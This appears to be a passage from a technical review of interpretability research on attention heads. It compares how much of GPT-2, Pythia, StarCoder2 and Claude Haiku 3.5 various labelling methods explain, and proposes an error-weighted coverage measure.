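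By this rule, 250 of GPT-2 xl's 1,200 heads match at least one relation, which leaves 79.2% without a label. To check the cutoff, Elhelo and Geva scored 1,200 random matrices with similar statistics, and only five passed. The labels are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the list of relations limits how many heads can be labeled.

To avoid relying on the list, they also used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. For each of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, they found the 30 tokens that the head's weights amplify most, listed the top five outputs for each token, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. It described one for 62% of heads. One head in Pythia 6.9B, for example, maps periods of time to longer ones, such as "week" to "month" and "month" to "year".

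GPT-4o's figure of 62% is probably too high. Five graduate students checked 272 of the heads. In 80% of cases, they agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern. In 87% of the disagreements, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the students could not see. If the sample is typical, GPT-4o described a nonexistent pattern in about 17% of all heads and missed a real one in about 3%. The share of heads with a real pattern would then be around 47%, so about half of the heads are left over instead of 38%.

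Even a correct description covers only part of what a head does. Thirty tokens are less than 0.1% of the vocabulary, and the choice of tokens matters a lot. When Elhelo and Geva instead picked the strongest entries in the whole table, the two selections for a head in GPT-2 xl had an average overlap of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

With this method, GPT-4o described 60–96% of heads in the middle and upper layers, but only 20–60% in the early and last layers. Elhelo and Geva suggest that early heads write information that later layers use and that need not correspond to any output word. An early previous-token head would therefore often get a label from its attention pattern but none from its weights.

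A label based on a head's weights describes what the head writes if it attends to a given word, but the head may rarely attend to that word. L8H11 in GPT-2 small has a name-copying score of 0.88 based on its weights. On the prompt "This is a document about" followed by a name, it copied the name in only 23% of cases. On a prompt that first listed other names, each paired with itself, it did so in 92% of cases. A researcher who tested only the first prompt might conclude that this head does not copy names.

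To see how common this problem is, Elhelo and Geva compared the two kinds of score across all heads. When each head could attend only to the word in question, the correlation in Llama-3.1 8B was 0.71 or higher for most relations. With normal attention it often stayed about as high, but it fell from 0.67 to 0.36 for mapping a word to its last letter. In Pythia 12B, the correlation for copying fell from 0.89 to 0.60.

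In one of the survey's removal tests, on Pythia 6.9B, removing the 45 heads with the highest country-to-capital scores reduced accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero, while removing 45 random heads left it at 96%. This is strong evidence that high scores identify heads that matter. It is weaker evidence for the labels, because only 26 heads pass the 15% cutoff for this relation, so the test also removed 19 heads that the survey would not have labelled. The random heads also did not come from the same layers as the high-scoring heads.

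### Clusters without names

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, tried to avoid fixed types. They treated each attention pattern as a picture, hid half of it, and trained an image model to fill in the missing half. They then grouped similar patterns using the model's internal summary of each one. They studied StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models with 720, 1,152 and 1,920 heads, on Java code cut to 256 tokens.

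The researchers clustered about 110,000 patterns for each head. Some clusters resemble the patterns of known head types, such as the diagonal lines of an induction head. Others show square blocks that repeat at different sizes, which the researchers believe nobody had documented before. The squares did not appear when the input was random tokens, so a survey that uses only random tokens could miss them.

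This method does not give a share of unexplained heads. It gives the number of clusters in each head, and a cluster is a group of similar pictures with no function assigned to it. Katzy and colleagues clustered each head separately, so clusters cannot be counted across a model as types can. Two patterns with similar squares also ended up in different clusters, because the image model processes the whole picture rather than the motifs in it.

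The clusters do contain some information about the model's behaviour. Katzy and colleagues used them to predict whether StarCoder2's completions were correct, on data where half were correct and half were not. Accuracy ranged from 55% to just over 70%, depending on the task. For several tasks it was below 60%, not much better than guessing.

### A model in which every head has a label

An older study, *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024), labelled all 16 heads of a much smaller model, which has two layers and no multi-layer perceptrons. It found two previous-token heads, one current-token head, two induction heads and 11 "multigram" heads, which store common sequences of tokens.

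Coverage is 100% partly because "multigram" is their name for every head that does not fit the other types. They did test each head, though, by replacing its output with its average, collecting the 1,000 predictions that worsened most, and checking each one against templates for induction, matching brackets and memorised sequences. The template that fit the most predictions decided the head's subtype. In their example, a head would count as a bracket head if 30% of its predictions fit brackets, 30% fit the memorised-sequence templates and 40% fit nothing.

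Three heads got the bracket label. The automatic check matched 98% of the predictions for one, 43.2% for another and 23.4% for the third. If we count heads, all three are fully explained, but the average match is 55%. Wang and colleagues then read the unmatched predictions by hand and concluded that nearly all of them fit their classification. They may well be right for a model with 16 heads, but reading predictions by hand would be hard to repeat in a model with thousands.

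The table compares the results, using the corrected figures for Xu's models.

| Method | Model | Heads labelled | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention scores, top-ranked heads only | 124M parameters | 28 of 144 | 80.6%, mostly unscreened |
| Attention scores, plus all first-token heads | 124M parameters | 57 of 144 | at most 60.4% |
| Attention scores, plus all first-token heads | Pythia 410M | at least 313 of 384 | at most 18.5% |
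| Weights, fixed list of relations | GPT-2 xl | 250 of 1,200 | 79.2% |
| Weights, described by GPT-4o | GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B | 62% of 2,224 | 38%, or about half after the human check |
| Clusters of attention patterns | StarCoder2 | none | not defined |
| Ablation, with a catch-all type | Two-layer model | 16 of 16 | 0% |

The models differ, but the methods probably account for most of the spread. The 80.6% and 60.4% figures are for the same model, and the 16.9% figure and the 81.5% coverage are both for Pythia 410M.

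### What the unclassified heads may be

Some unclassified heads may belong to a type that the detector suite omits. Xu lists several types that the six detectors do not cover, including heads that lower the score of a word they attend to and backup heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues found another candidate in GPT-2 small by comparing the weights of every pair of heads. The output of L4H7, which they call an "Identity Head", overlaps strongly with what many later heads read. None of the standard attention detectors tests for this type.

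Existing labels can also influence the search for new ones. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared two measures of how strongly heads are connected. Under the older measure, the 20 strongest connections of each kind involved 16 heads with a known type and 30 without. Under their own, the strongest connections were concentrated among heads with known types, and they count this in its favour. This is a reasonable test if the known types cover most of the heads that matter. Otherwise, it penalises a measure for finding important heads that nobody has classified.

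Other unclassified heads may mix several behaviours, none common enough to pass the cutoff. Suppose a head gives all its attention to the induction target in 10% of 256-token sequences, to the previous token in another 10%, to the current token in another 10%, and to an earlier copy of the current token in another 10%. In the remaining sequences it spreads its attention evenly. On average it puts about 10% of its attention on each of the four targets, a selectivity of about 26× with the printed baseline and 29× with the measured one. A 30× cutoff therefore leaves it unclassified, although it follows a standard type exactly in 40% of sequences.

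The inspection of GPT-2 small with sparse autoencoders suggests that mixtures are common, at least in a small model. Elhelo and Geva's labels suggest that they are rarer in larger models. Among heads that match at least one relation, the share matching relations from several categories is 38% in GPT-2 xl, 20% in Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. The trend is uncertain because these figures only cover mixtures of the listed relations, and Elhelo and Geva used different settings for the Llama models.

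A function may also be spread over several heads, each doing too little of it to be labeled. If eight heads each put 5% of their attention on the induction target, each would score about 13× on 256 tokens, and a survey would count no induction heads. Together they could copy as much as one head that puts 40% there. The two unclassified heads in Xu's top 30 have highest scores of 11× to 13×. They could each be doing part of a shared function or simply have diffuse attention, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

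There is some evidence that induction is not spread widely across heads. In Pythia 410M, 71 heads clear the noise floor and only 11 reach 50×, yet removing those 11 left the model with no correct answers, so the other 60 could not do the task without them. But the intact model got only 3.7% of the sequences right, so a modest contribution from the weaker heads would not have shown up.

Luger and colleagues set a stricter standard, which requires a behaviour that makes sense only when several heads are viewed together. The heads that track line width in Claude Haiku 3.5 do not meet it, because each can be understood on its own even though they cooperate. Luger and colleagues would also like to find a function hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which looks interpretable when it is strongly active. If such functions exist, some would be in heads that already have a label, and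 a survey's unclassified share would understate how much is unexplained.

They also point out that a head can mix several behaviours without any of them being spread across heads. A head can write in many directions, so its output alone can be enough for later layers to distinguish two unrelated behaviours. A neuron in a multi-layer perceptron writes in only one direction, so the model needs other neurons to determine which of its meanings applies. Studying a mixed head alone could therefore explain it, but this would not work for a head that carries only a fragment of a behaviour.

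Finally, an unclassified head may be idle. Many idle heads should already have the first-token label, so the unclassified ones would be those that attend to some other token, as some heads in OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 appear to do.

### Two heads that close study did not settle

Careful study of a single head may also fail to explain it fully. The answer-selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5 got its name from earlier work on multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues looked at the text that activates it most strongly and found no multiple-choice questions.

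In every case the researchers examined, the head copied the content at the token it attended to, much as an induction head does. The rule for choosing that token is harder to work out. They loosely describe the head as doing a general lookup of relevant content, based on only a handful of examples.

The same-set suppression head is in the middle layers of the same model. The tokens it attends from and to are mostly places, with some people and teams. In the examples, it attended from a place to something that doesn't belong to it. From "Madrid" it attended to Messi instead of Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. From "Europe" it attended to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

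Luger and colleagues tested this on 185 sentences that list five cities and say they are all in one country, though one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. In the model's running state, the vectors for a country and its cities are somewhat similar, with an average cosine similarity of +0.17. After the head applies its query and key weights, the similarity is −0.47 for a country and its own cities and about zero for other cities, which steers the head's attention away from the country's own cities.

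If this rule defined a standard head type, the head would easily pass that type's detector, but the rule fits much less well on ordinary text. Some of the head's strongest examples do not involve places, and in others all the places come from the same region. The researchers think they have found only part of what the head does with places.

One example took several steps to explain. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written information about Zambia at the "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as the rule predicts. With 51 other African countries the median was 0.27, well below 0.87, so the rule does not account for all of the attention that "Ivory" gives.

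A detector that scores attention between tokens would record this only as attention to a common word. It could not find the match because the information about Zambia was in the model's running state at that position, not in the token.

### Measuring how much output a label explains

A head count treats the same-set suppression head as either explained or unexplained, and neither is accurate. An alternative is to measure how much of a head's work its label accounts for. Let $d_h$ be the rise in prediction error when head $h$ is removed, and let $r_h$ be the fraction of that rise that disappears when an idealised version of the label takes the head's place. Coverage is then

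$$C = \frac{\sum_h d_h\, r_h}{\sum_h d_h}.$$

The following example takes its two values of $r_h$ from Adam Scherlis's test in small models and uses invented numbers for everything else:

| Label | Rise in error when removed | Fraction recovered by the label |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0.10 | 99% |
| Induction | 0.20 | 65% |
| First-token | 0.00 | – |
| None | 0.20 | 0% |

Three of the four heads have a label, so coverage is 75% by head count. By prediction error, it is (0.099 + 0.130) / 0.50, or 46%. The first-token head doesn't affect this second figure, so there is no need to decide whether to count idle heads.

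Other heads can compensate for a removed one, so the rises from removing heads one at a time do not add up to the effect of removing them all, and a backup head may have a rise of zero. Replacing all the labelled heads with idealised versions at once would avoid this problem by testing the labels together. The result would also depend on the text. A head that matters only for rare inputs would have almost no weight on web text, but could be the most important head in a test made up of those inputs.

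Another approach ignores individual heads and measures how well a set of learned features reproduces the output of a whole attention layer. Luger and colleagues compare three such methods. Sparse autoencoders work on the output after the model has computed its attention, multi-token transcoders reuse the model's attention patterns, and low-rank sparse attention learns new ones. All three can in principle handle mixed heads and functions spread over several heads, because they look for directions in the layer's combined output.

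In all three methods, each feature writes in a single direction. Induction can copy any token, so it needs many directions, and the methods split it into many features even though it is arguably one behaviour. The number of features is therefore a poor measure of the number of behaviours. Features could also reproduce nearly all of a layer's output before anyone knew what they meant, so the share of output reconstructed is at best an upper limit on the share explained.

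Luger and colleagues propose a more direct test for a mixed head such as the line-width head. Researchers would build three separate heads, one for each of its behaviours, and check whether together they reproduce the original head's output. Any part they failed to reproduce would be the unexplained share for that head. The answer-selection head can't be tested this way yet, because nobody has written down a rule for it that could be built.
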